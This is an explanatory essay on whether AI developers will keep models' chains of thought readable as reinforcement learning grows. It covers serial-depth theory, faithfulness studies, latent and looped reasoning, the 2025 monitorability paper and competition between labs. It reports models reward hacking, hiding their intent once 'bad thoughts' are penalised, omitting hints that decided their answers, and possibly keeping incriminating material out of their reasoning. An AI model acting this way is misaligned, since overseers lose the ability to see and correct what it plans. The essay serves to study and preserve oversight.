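# Will AI developers keep chains of thought readable as reinforcement learning grows?

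## Readable reasoning, its alternatives and the 2025 appeal to preserve it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Since 2024, the strongest of these models have handled hard problems by writing out their working, sometimes thousands of words of it, before answering or taking an action such as running a command. Researchers call this working the chain of thought, or CoT. It makes the models much more capable, and it lets a person, or a second model acting as a monitor, check for signs that the system is about to cheat on a test or deceive its users. Hashim (2026) recalls in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI credited such monitoring with helping it catch misaligned behaviour in a model it was training in 2025.

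Chains of thought are readable partly by luck. Models perform better when they write out their reasoning, and that reasoning resembles English because they learned from human text. A developer who found a stronger or cheaper way for a model to reason would have a commercial motive to adopt it. Training that rewards only results may also make the reasoning less like English, even if nobody wants that.

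### Why a transformer writes its working down

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions in the text into each vector, and another step transforms each vector on its own. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called a forward pass, yields one token, which the software adds to the end of the text before running the stack again.

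A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information inside it moves only up to higher layers and across to later tokens. A result computed in layer 80 at one token cannot reach layer 10 at the next, because layer 10 receives only what the layers below it computed. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the only way around this is through the tokens the model writes. Each new token is fed back in at the bottom layer and carries some of what the top layers computed.

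How much this matters depends on the problem. A machine can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. This takes many additions but few sequential steps, so a transformer with a hundred layers might do it in a single pass. A harder problem is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a huge number whose factors nobody knows, and repeat this on the result a thousand times. No known method reaches the last value without computing the earlier ones, however many processors run in parallel. The transformer runs out of layers, so it has to write down an intermediate value, read it back and continue from there.

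Earlier proofs showed that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a constant number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC0, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) build on these proofs in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showing that a chain of thought lets such a model do inherently serial computation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, under widely believed conjectures, planning a course of action in an uncertain environment is one of the problems that shallow circuits cannot solve. An overseer would also want to see planning written out more than any other reasoning.

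These results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not settle which practical tasks a given model can finish without writing out intermediate steps. They also require only that the model write tokens, which need not be intelligible to people.

### What reinforcement learning does to the text

Chains of thought are readable because of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Korbak and colleagues call the resulting tendency to reason in words much as people use them a "natural language prior". Developers then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In outcome-based RL, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer, without grading the chain of thought itself. According to Korbak and colleagues, this stage treats the chain of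 thought largely like the model's internal numbers, shaping it only through its contribution to a rewarded result.

When the chain of thought isn't graded, it may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. This helps an overseer, but training also doesn't reward clear English in the chain of thought, so it may become harder to read.

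The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a model, R1-Zero, by RL alone, with no worked examples to imitate. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reproduces a passage in which DeepSeek's researchers describe how the model, without being told to, thought for steadily longer over training, generating hundreds to thousands of tokens and taking up strategies such as reflecting on its own steps.

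The reasoning also became harder to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, lists poor readability and language mixing among the model's faults, and attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning and trained on those first. It then ran RL with language consistency as one of the aims, followed by further rounds of supervised training and RL. Outcome-based RL had thus made the text less readable within a single training run, and DeepSeek could restore readability when it chose to, though the *Brief analysis* reports that this reduced performance somewhat.

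RL doesn't always make reasoning longer, though. In the experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the median response length of two small models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, fell during training. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Liu and colleagues that longer output does not imply better results. RL moves the text toward whatever earns reward in that setting, whether longer or shorter, and readability doesn't count unless someone adds it to the reward.

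### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability mean different things, though people who discuss chains of thought often use the words interchangeably. Reasoning is legible if a human or another model can read and understand it. It is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well someone who sees what the model produces can tell whether the model has a given property, such as an intent to cheat. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) repeats an earlier definition of monitorability, "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions".

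An experiment by Anthropic in April 2025 shows how legible, faithful and monitorable reasoning differ. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the researchers put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Suppose a model would answer B to a question, but receives a hint pointing to C and writes three paragraphs in favour of C without mentioning the hint. Its reasoning is legible, but unfaithful because it leaves out what decided the answer. Whether it is monitorable depends on what the overseer wants to know. Someone who reads only those paragraphs will miss the model's use of the hint, but may still be able to check them for dangerous advice.

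The percentages probably overstate the unfaithfulness. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful under other measures.

Evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer is poor evidence that a monitor can judge that reasoning, even when the monitor has the correct answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had open-weight models analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. In one model, they found an internal direction associated with the step "identifies a vulnerability". Removing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing a random direction changed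 between 5 and 11, which is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the answer. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct reference answer, and asked whether the analysis was right. The jury's exact accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. In one case it unanimously accepted a claim that embedded null characters would overflow a buffer, although the C functions in question all stop at the same terminator, so no overflow follows. An independent human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the human labels, so the material contained information that the jury failed to use.

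The samples are small, and judging security analyses is harder than noticing a model write that it is going to cheat. Still, monitorability turns out to depend on the reader as well as the text, and it can fail because of the reader. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) takes a similar view. It treats monitorability as a more concrete target than faithfulness and offers measures that are easy to run for two aspects of it, legibility and coverage (roughly, whether the text contains the reasoning a reader would need).

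Researchers use two other quantities as proxies for monitorability when they can't measure it directly. No-CoT capability is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. The higher it is, the less the model needs to write its reasoning out. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. A model that does this well could also keep incriminating material out. OpenAI studied both in November 2026 and found that better text prediction in base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while RL and training on model-generated data could raise controllability. OpenAI calls the two quantities imperfect proxies, but takes them together as a sign that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models scale.

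### Compressed reasoning, recurrent depth, latent reasoning

The mildest departure from readable text is compressed reasoning. The model still writes ordinary tokens, but its chain of thought becomes shorter or stranger until a reader struggles to follow it. It may drop grammar, switch between languages or give words private meanings. R1-Zero showed a mild form of this. Penalising length to save computing can also encourage it, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such a penalty might lead a model to leave important steps out of its written reasoning. Deng, Choi and Shieber proposed a related technique in 2024, which trains a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass. In all these cases, long computations still have to go through tokens. A better monitor may be able to decode them, and a developer can retrain the model for clarity, as DeepSeek did.

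Recurrent depth changes the machine. The model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which is why engineers also speak of a looped transformer. What it writes may be flawless English, but more thinking lies behind each word and the model needs fewer words. The change comes in degrees. A stack of 60 layers run twice goes no deeper than an ordinary stack of 120, and nothing in principle stops a developer from running it fifty times. (The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses the technique, as Hashim relates.)

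A looped model can do more opaque computation than its number of loops suggests. Transformers store some of the vectors they compute for each token in a key-value cache, so that later tokens can attend to them. A looped model would need separate storage for every loop, but a designer may save memory by letting loops share slots. The LessWrong post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) describes a model with up to ten loops per token and room to store five. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so the next token can read a sixth-loop result during its own first loop. Information then passes from a late loop to an early one without becoming text. Repeated over thousands of tokens, this would let opaque computation grow with the length of the passage, even if the visible words were filler.

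In latent reasoning, a model carries its reasoning from step to step as internal numbers instead of text, a form that researchers nickname "neuralese". COCONUT, a 2024 prototype from Meta, feeds the vector from the model's top layer back in at the bottom as the next input, with no token in between. A vector can hold far more information than a token. A choice among some 150,000 vocabulary items conveys about 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds about 131,000. Other designs train the model on invented tokens that match no human word, feed back a blend of several candidate words, or run a channel of vectors beside the ordinary text. With such a channel, an observer sees sentences while part of the reasoning happens in the vectors.

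When a model reasons without text, researchers can examine only the numbers in its hidden states. A Google DeepMind team has argued that it can often work out what those numbers encode in one such model, DiffusionGemma. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, welcomes the work but doubts that this kind of decoding could fully replace a chain of thought, and predicts that it will become less effective as models grow.

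### Opaque serial depth

Engineers needed a way to say how far a given design has gone along this road. Counting layers will not do, since nobody agrees on what counts as a layer in an unfamiliar architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, borrowed a measure from the theory of computation. Write the whole model out as a circuit of elementary operations, each taking at most two inputs. The depth of the circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, in other words the number of operations that have to happen one after another even with unlimited parallel hardware. The depth of a neural network is the smallest depth that any circuit of reasonable size needs to compute the same function:

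depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of length(P)).

The limit on size is necessary because a gigantic lookup table could imitate any network at trivial depth.

The next step is to mark certain points in the computation, such as the written tokens, as interpretable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of dependent computation between one interpretable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer every token is such a point, so the longest opaque stretch is a single forward pass, however many tokens the model writes. In practice the team calculates an upper bound, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is intractable. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

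Opaque depth differs sharply between architectures. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and T tokens, it grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so longer documents add little depth. If recurrent blocks pass a hidden state from token to token, depth grows as (L + T) log D, which is linear in the length of the text. With latent reasoning, it grows as the transformer's figure multiplied by the number of latent steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound in terms of L, D and T for a model that can store vectors in a memory that persists between queries, process them further and store them again.

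This all depends on which points count as interpretable, and the authors concede that no clean formal definition exists. They suggest two tests. The first is whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only that point. The second is what training optimised the point to do. Text that began as imitation of human writing, and has since been under only weak pressure to change, is probably still readable.

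Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood (2026) turned the training-history test into a rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They call a point "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable material there during pretraining. The developer must not have enlarged the set of possible outputs since then, which excludes COCONUT's vectors and invented tokens. The developer also must not have altered the model so that it processes the tokens as another type of data, such as an encoding of its own hidden states. The longest opaque stretch between such points is the model's NLS depth.

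Ordinary training does not change NLS depth, even if RL makes a chain of thought unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted a number that a developer could calculate from the architecture and the training plan before training starts, and could therefore report. As a result, NLS depth captures recurrent depth and latent reasoning but not compressed reasoning. A low value shows that a model must put long computations into tokens, but not that anyone can read those tokens.

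For a standard transformer Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17),

where the hidden size is the width of the vectors and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the fact about sums above: nearly all the work in a layer consists of adding up products, and n terms take log₂ n rounds of pairwise addition. The 17 collects the constants. It contains 7 for attention heads of width 128, 2 for an inner block four times as wide as the vectors, and 8 for small fixed operations. The formula also assumes that attention covers the whole text, which makes it an overestimate for the many current models that attend to only part of it.

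For a model with 100 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) processing a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the whole stack contributes 8,600. The table shows how various changes affect that total.

| Change to the example model | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| None | 8,600 |
| Text shortened to 1,024 tokens | 7,900 |
| Hidden size doubled to 16,384 | 9,000 |
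| All layers run twice per token | 17,200 |
| 1,000 latent steps in place of written tokens | 8,600,000 |

Making the model twice as wide adds less than 5% to its depth. Looping it k times multiplies depth by k, and a thousand latent steps multiply it by a thousand, as Redwood Research explains in the appendix to an earlier version of the paper. An ordinary model that writes a thousand tokens can also perform up to 8.6 million operations in sequence, but it has to write a token every 8,600 operations, whereas a model that reasons in latent steps never has to write any.

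Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a figure above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The figure has risen slowly in recent years because developers have added serial computation by having models write more. Doubling the figure through looping would equal years of ordinary growth. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition, which counts some long but computationally trivial sequences. The Google team's figures for Gemma 3 are not comparable with these because that team allows different elementary operations.

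### The 2025 position paper

The most prominent warning that readable reasoning might be lost came well before these measures existed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared on 15 July 2025 and was revised that December. Of its 41 authors, 22 listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as their affiliation, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Researchers at rival companies seldom sign a joint position on how to build their products. Another six authors came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The rest included staff of Meta and Amazon, the academic Yoshua Bengio, and people from independent safety groups such as Apollo Research, METR and Redwood. Four experts endorsed the paper: Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic.

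Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why chains of thought are readable enough to monitor. The first is necessity. On hard tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, for the architectural reasons above, and by default people can understand what it writes. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company's control, probably require long planning, so a model attempting them would have to write some of that planning in its chain of thought. The second is propensity. Even when a model could do a task without writing out its reasoning, it tends to write it out anyway. For example, models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" before doing so.

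Necessity is a much stronger basis for monitoring than propensity because it lasts as long as the architecture does, whereas propensity is a habit that training can change or that a model may drop if it realises its reasoning is being read. The 2025 appeal acknowledges that it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far has depended on either. It also notes that necessity has limits, since some dangerous actions may need little reasoning and a model might write down only the harmless part of its thinking. A chain of thought that shows nothing harmful on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of safety.

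The 2025 appeal listed four developments that could end the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning. The first was more outcome-based RL. In older training, nearly all the pressure came from data that humans had written or judged, which helped keep the reasoning legible. A large increase in training on results alone removes that influence, and experiments from 2020 and 2022 had already shown language models drifting away from legible English under such rewards. The second was direct supervision of the chain of thought. Developers might train it for brevity, style or inoffensiveness, and so teach the model to write reasoning that doesn't match its computation. The third was indirect pressure. Training the final answer to please a rater may alter the reasoning, since largely the same weights produce both. If a company keeps using its monitor to find and patch loopholes in training,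 then over many runs it may also favour models whose cheating the monitor does not detect. The fourth was new architectures that reason in a continuous latent space and might not need to put any thoughts into words.

More RL and indirect pressure could make reasoning less readable without anyone deciding to give up readability. Switching architectures would require that decision and, of the changes listed, is the only one that would remove a model's need to reason in readable text.

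The 2025 appeal made moderate requests of frontier companies. It asked them to develop evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany a model's release), and weigh the scores in decisions about training and deployment. Its examples left companies room for judgment. A company whose model became less monitorable during training might return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and accept the loss in performance. Researchers now use the term "monitorability tax" for the performance, money or time a developer gives up to keep a model monitorable. If supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable, the company might reasonably accept the trade. A company considering an architecture without a readable chain of thought might think about whether to proceed and, if it deployed the model, document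 the decision in the system card.

The paper makes no recommendation on whether to show chains of thought to users. Users who see them could spot and report problems, but a company that displays its model's raw thoughts has a strong incentive to train them to look respectable. The paper also cautions that a firm commitment to protect the chain of thought in its present form could rule out some useful way of intervening on a model's reasoning. It recommends chain-of-thought monitoring only as an addition to other safety research.

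According to a note on the title page, the paper gives the views of its individual authors and not necessarily those of their institutions. No company signed it or is bound by it. A company could follow all of its recommendations and still release a latent-reasoning model, provided it weighed the loss of readable reasoning and explained its decision in the system card.

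## The case that competition will push developers away from readable text

In March 2025, four months before that appeal, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that one language model could read another's chain of thought and catch it exploiting loopholes. Penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent, so OpenAI advised against training chains of thought to sound nice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the advice in the thread *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In the same thread, he predicted how companies might come to abandon that advice.

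Kokotajlo expected researchers to discover, probably within a few years, that much more RL turns chains of thought into an efficient but alien language, and that models perform better when trained to think in neuralese. Executives would then face a choice: "Abandon the faithful CoT golden era, or fall behind competitors." They could avoid this choice only if companies and governments made sure that every big developer kept its reasoning readable. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely, since it would take a lot of work, renewed goodwill between rivals and possibly regulation. He expected a race to the bottom in which most or all companies gave up readable reasoning.

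The argument is that text is a narrow channel between one step of a model's thinking and the next, and that a wider channel would make models more capable or cheaper to run. Once that is true, several companies will discover it. Companies that stay with text will lose customers and investment to those that switch, so even developers that would prefer to keep using text will switch.

### How narrow text is

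Picking one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), while a vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to about 7,700 times as much. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* gives a more cautious figure for the compression, over 1000 to 1, and lists examples of what may be lost, such as the model's uncertainty and the alternatives it was considering. If a model is split 55 to 45 between two approaches to a proof, the software picks one, and the word it writes doesn't show how close the other came.

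The loss matters most when an intermediate result is large. In the earlier example of repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder, a 2,048-bit remainder has about 617 decimal digits. At three digits per token, the model needs about 206 forward passes to write out one remainder, whereas a single vector can nominally hold 64 such remainders.

Nominal room is not usable information, though. The numbers in a vector overlap in what they encode, and their last digits may be noise. If engineers could round each number from 16 bits to 8 without changing the model's answers, half of the room was empty to begin with. Part of the rest concerns matters such as spelling and grammar, which are of no use once the model has written the word. The remainder helps only if the layers that receive it have learned to read it, and the bottom layers of an ordinary transformer have only ever learned to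 read tokens. (The 17 bits are a ceiling as well. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half conveys one bit.)

The comparison also leaves out attention, which carries information to later tokens without turning it into text. Only a result that has to go back down to a lower layer must pass through words. The narrow channel therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing, but has much less effect on how much it can remember. For many problems that result is small, perhaps a number or a decision about what to try next, and a few words can carry it.

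Text may even have an advantage over vectors, because a model that writes "7" passes on exactly 7, while a vector that encodes something close to 7 also passes on the error, and such errors can add up over thousands of steps. The bandwidth figures show that text could be holding models back, but only experiments can measure by how much.

### Whether a wider channel pays

Developers have a commercial reason to cut written reasoning, because every token uses computing power and keeps the customer waiting. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* points out that a model is cheaper to run if it does more of its work internally before writing each token, and so writes fewer tokens. Looping, which means running the same block of layers more than once, can also save memory. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post on OpenAI's new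 model, quotes an estimate that running the block twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). By that estimate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion.

Making a model easier to monitor can also make it more expensive to run. The business site Inc. Russia describes OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, which becomes expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

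The growth of RL strengthens the case. In pretraining, a transformer can learn from every position in a text at once, because the text already contains each next word. A model that passes a hidden state from token to token can't do this, since it must finish one token before starting the next. That has been the main practical reason to avoid such designs. In RL, however, any model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, so the transformer loses much of its advantage.

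As a simplified example, suppose recurrence makes pretraining ten times slower and leaves RL unchanged. If pretraining takes up 99% of the training time, the whole run takes 9.9 times as long. If it takes up half, the run takes 5.5 times as long, and if it takes up a tenth, 1.9 times. A developer could avoid most of this slowdown by pretraining an ordinary transformer and adding the recurrence afterwards, as Meta did with COCONUT. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* asks whether RL has now grown enough to make recurrent models worthwhile, as its author had predicted the year before.

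But so far nobody has publicly shown that reasoning without text makes a frontier model better. COCONUT needed fewer steps than a model that wrote its reasoning out, but it was less accurate on school mathematics. Even *What is neuralese?*, a September 2026 post that calls for protests and regulation to stop the technique, says its theoretical benefits "have not really been demonstrated or realized".

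There are also reasons to expect diminishing returns from looping. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a new layer gives a model more room for knowledge and ways of thinking, while a looped layer applies the same knowledge again. Its author asked an AI model, Claude Fable, to estimate the difference. Counting the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as one generation, Fable guessed that doubling the number of layers would gain 0.25 generations with real layers and 0.03 with looped ones. Looping also uses computing power that could go into writing more tokens, so on a fixed computing budget, adding loops must eventually do more harm than good.

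Published experiments suggest that this point may come early. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops during training. Ouro, a later model, used four, and Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion parameters, uses two. These figures come from a literature survey that Fable also wrote for *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author admits to having read few of the papers. None of these models is close to the size of a commercial frontier model.

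A company that abandoned text altogether would also give up two sources of training data. Models learned to reason in words from human writing, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and no comparable body of vector reasoning exists for them to imitate. James Chua, replying to Kokotajlo in the 2025 thread, added that models can learn from one another's written reasoning because they share a language.

On this evidence, a little more hidden computation before each token is probably worthwhile, at least in some designs, but nothing published shows that eliminating the tokens is. Kokotajlo's dilemma arises only if the advantage is large. An advantage of a few per cent would give executives a reason to loop some layers, but little reason to give up their ability to read what a model is planning.

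### Whether rivals will find it, and buyers will care

If a large advantage exists, one company is unlikely to remain the only one that has it. Researchers have published work on looped transformers since 2023, Meta has described COCONUT in full, and The Information reported on Astra's architecture before the model came out. A company that wanted to stay with text could not assume that its competitors didn't know about the alternative.

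But companies that know about a technique may still struggle to make it work. In one of the papers that Fable summarised, ordinary looped transformers with 318 million parameters got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, though a stabilised version trained with up to twelve. Engineers have struggled since the 1990s with the instability of networks that feed their own output back in. If the remedy is difficult and secret, one company could hold the advantage for some time. The others would be under pressure to catch up but unable to, and might keep using readable text because they had nothing better.

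The claim that a cautious company would lose customers depends on how readily buyers switch. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, American models received roughly 70% of the traffic a year ago and now receive about 30%, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-July, Chinese models were processing 58% of the tokens that American firms sent through the service. Fortune attributes the change to price and performance. Buyers who can switch to another country's models within a year would presumably also leave a company whose models cost twice as much because they reason in English.

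This behaviour is strongest on OpenRouter, because the service exists to make switching easy, and Fortune adds that American laboratories still lead on the hardest reasoning. Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue, since low-priced models attract bulk work. More importantly, the Chinese models did not win their share by dropping readable reasoning. The leading companies on the service publish the weights of many of their models, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with the serial depth that long latent reasoning would give it. Buyers do move away from high prices, but developers can lower prices in other ways and keep readable text.

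Some buyers also want to read the reasoning. In the 2025 thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes trying Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose chain of thought was visible, after OpenAI's o3-mini failed at a task at work. By reading the chain of thought, nostalgebraist saw that the model needed more room to work through one part of the task, and switched to Claude. This is one user's experience, and it applies only where the company shows customers its model's reasoning.

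### The choice as a two-developer game

Even if every step so far holds, a company might decide that readable reasoning is worth the sacrifice. Whether it can sustain that choice depends on what its rivals do, as a simple game illustrates. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep readable text or drop it. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, including revenue, prestige and safety. A's payoff comes first.

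| | B keeps text | B drops text |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps text** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops text** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps text, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops text, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Dropping text is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop text and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

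The argument applies even to cautious executives. Mint's *Caution*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from September 2026, compares the companies' position to a security dilemma in international relations, in which one country arms itself to be safe, its neighbours arm in response and all end up less safe. The column cites Anthropic's statement in June that it could not simply pause its work on self-improving AI, because the "least cautious actors" would catch up. A company could use the same reasoning to justify giving up readable chains of thought, though Anthropic was not discussing them.

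Now suppose readable text is useful inside the company. Engineers read it to find out why a model fails and to catch the model cheating on training tasks before the cheating earns more reward. If only one developer drops readable text, it gets a cheaper model but finds faults more slowly than its rival, so its payoff is only 2.5.

| | B keeps text | B drops text |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps text** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
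| **A drops text** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps text, A now does better by keeping it too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B drops text, A still does better by dropping it. Both keeping and both dropping are stable, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects of the other. (The payoff when both drop stays at 2 because a handicap that both share costs neither of them ground. If text were so useful that keeping it alone paid more than 2, a developer would keep it whatever its rival did.)

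If A thinks that B will keep text with probability p, A's average payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) for keeping text and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) for dropping it. Keeping is better when p is greater than two thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with more competitors. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping text, and a switch by any one of them would leave A behind. The chance that all four keep it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below two thirds, so A would switch even though all four would probably have kept text.

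The kind of game developers are playing depends mainly on whether a company would gain more from being the only one to drop text than readable reasoning is worth to it. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI values readable reasoning highly. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* reports that the chains of thought of OpenAI's o3 were nearly unreadable in places, and that those of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became progressively more legible. This suggests that OpenAI corrected the problem on purpose while competing as hard as ever. But correcting strange wording may require little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if readability meant forgoing a much stronger model.

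Both sides of that comparison can change. More RL reduces the disadvantages of recurrent designs and so increases the benefit of switching to them. The in-house value of text may fall as models improve because, as nostalgebraist concedes, people will have little to add to the reasoning of a model far more capable than they are. Both changes would move developers from the second game towards the first. But nostalgebraist expects habit to slow the move. If the best models reason in text until that point, companies will have built their methods around text and may not notice when they no longer need it.

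In the second game, each developer's beliefs about the others also matter. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the reports about Astra by saying that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He had reason to worry, because a false report that a competitor has dropped text can make a company switch just as a true one can. Pachocki added that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but *What is neuralese?* notes that outsiders have no direct evidence for OpenAI's claims about depth. Redwood's researchers have proposed that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. Such disclosure could be enough to keep everyone on text in the second game, but in the first, companies would only learn sooner that a rival had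 switched.

Other kinds of disclosure may do harm. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Publishing an architecture's depth is meant to reveal a safety choice, not a lead in capabilities, but a competitor might read a sudden increase in depth as a sign of both.

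Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the first team to finish wins everything, but AI companies have so far released new models every few months, which gives them a chance to respond to one another. Suppose the developers in the first game play it again with every new model, and each responds to a rival's switch by dropping text permanently. A developer that switches earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, while one that keeps text earns 3 each time. Keeping text is better for any developer that values each round more than half as much as the one before it. So developers can have reason to keep their models' reasoning readable even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that rivals notice a switch quickly and that no company expects its next model to give it a decisive lead, since that company would have no later rounds to lose.

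The game treats dropping text as a single decision, but a looped model lets a developer go a little further each time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, worries that such a model has a "dial" which a company could set low at first and easily turn up later. Deepening an ordinary transformer slows all of pretraining, whereas a developer can train a looped model mostly at a low setting and hope that it works at a higher one, as Huginn did when its designers ran it with 64 loops. *What is neuralese?* predicts that companies will keep turning up the dial until regulation or their own staff stop them, and reports that some safety researchers fear a series of steps, each reasonable by itself, that together remove the safeguard. If extra loops soon stop helping, as the small experiments suggest, developers will stop adding them early. If they keep helping, each step will bring a small gain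 that competitors will struggle to detect, so the threat of retaliation that protects text in the repeated game will be weak.

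## The case that developers will keep reasoning in text

Some researchers expect that, for years to come, companies would lose more than they gained by moving their models' reasoning out of text. They think this is true even for companies with little interest in safety, because text is easier to train on, pass between systems and debug.

### Why text is easy to train on

Pretraining on human writing gives a model a head start at reasoning in words that it lacks with vectors or invented symbols, and an experiment at IBM suggests how large that head start is. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave language models 64 new tokens with no meaning and trained them to reason in short strings of these instead of English. When they used RL alone, Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 82.0% of the problems in MATH-500,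 a set of competition mathematics questions, compared with 82.4% before the training.

The method worked only after a warm-up that relied on English. The IBM team put a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer into one sequence, and blocked the answer from attending to the written solution, so that anything it needed from the English had to come through the new tokens. The team then removed the English and trained the model to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, followed by RL, the score rose to 90.8%. A company that wanted its model to reason in such tokens would still need good reasoning in words to begin the training.

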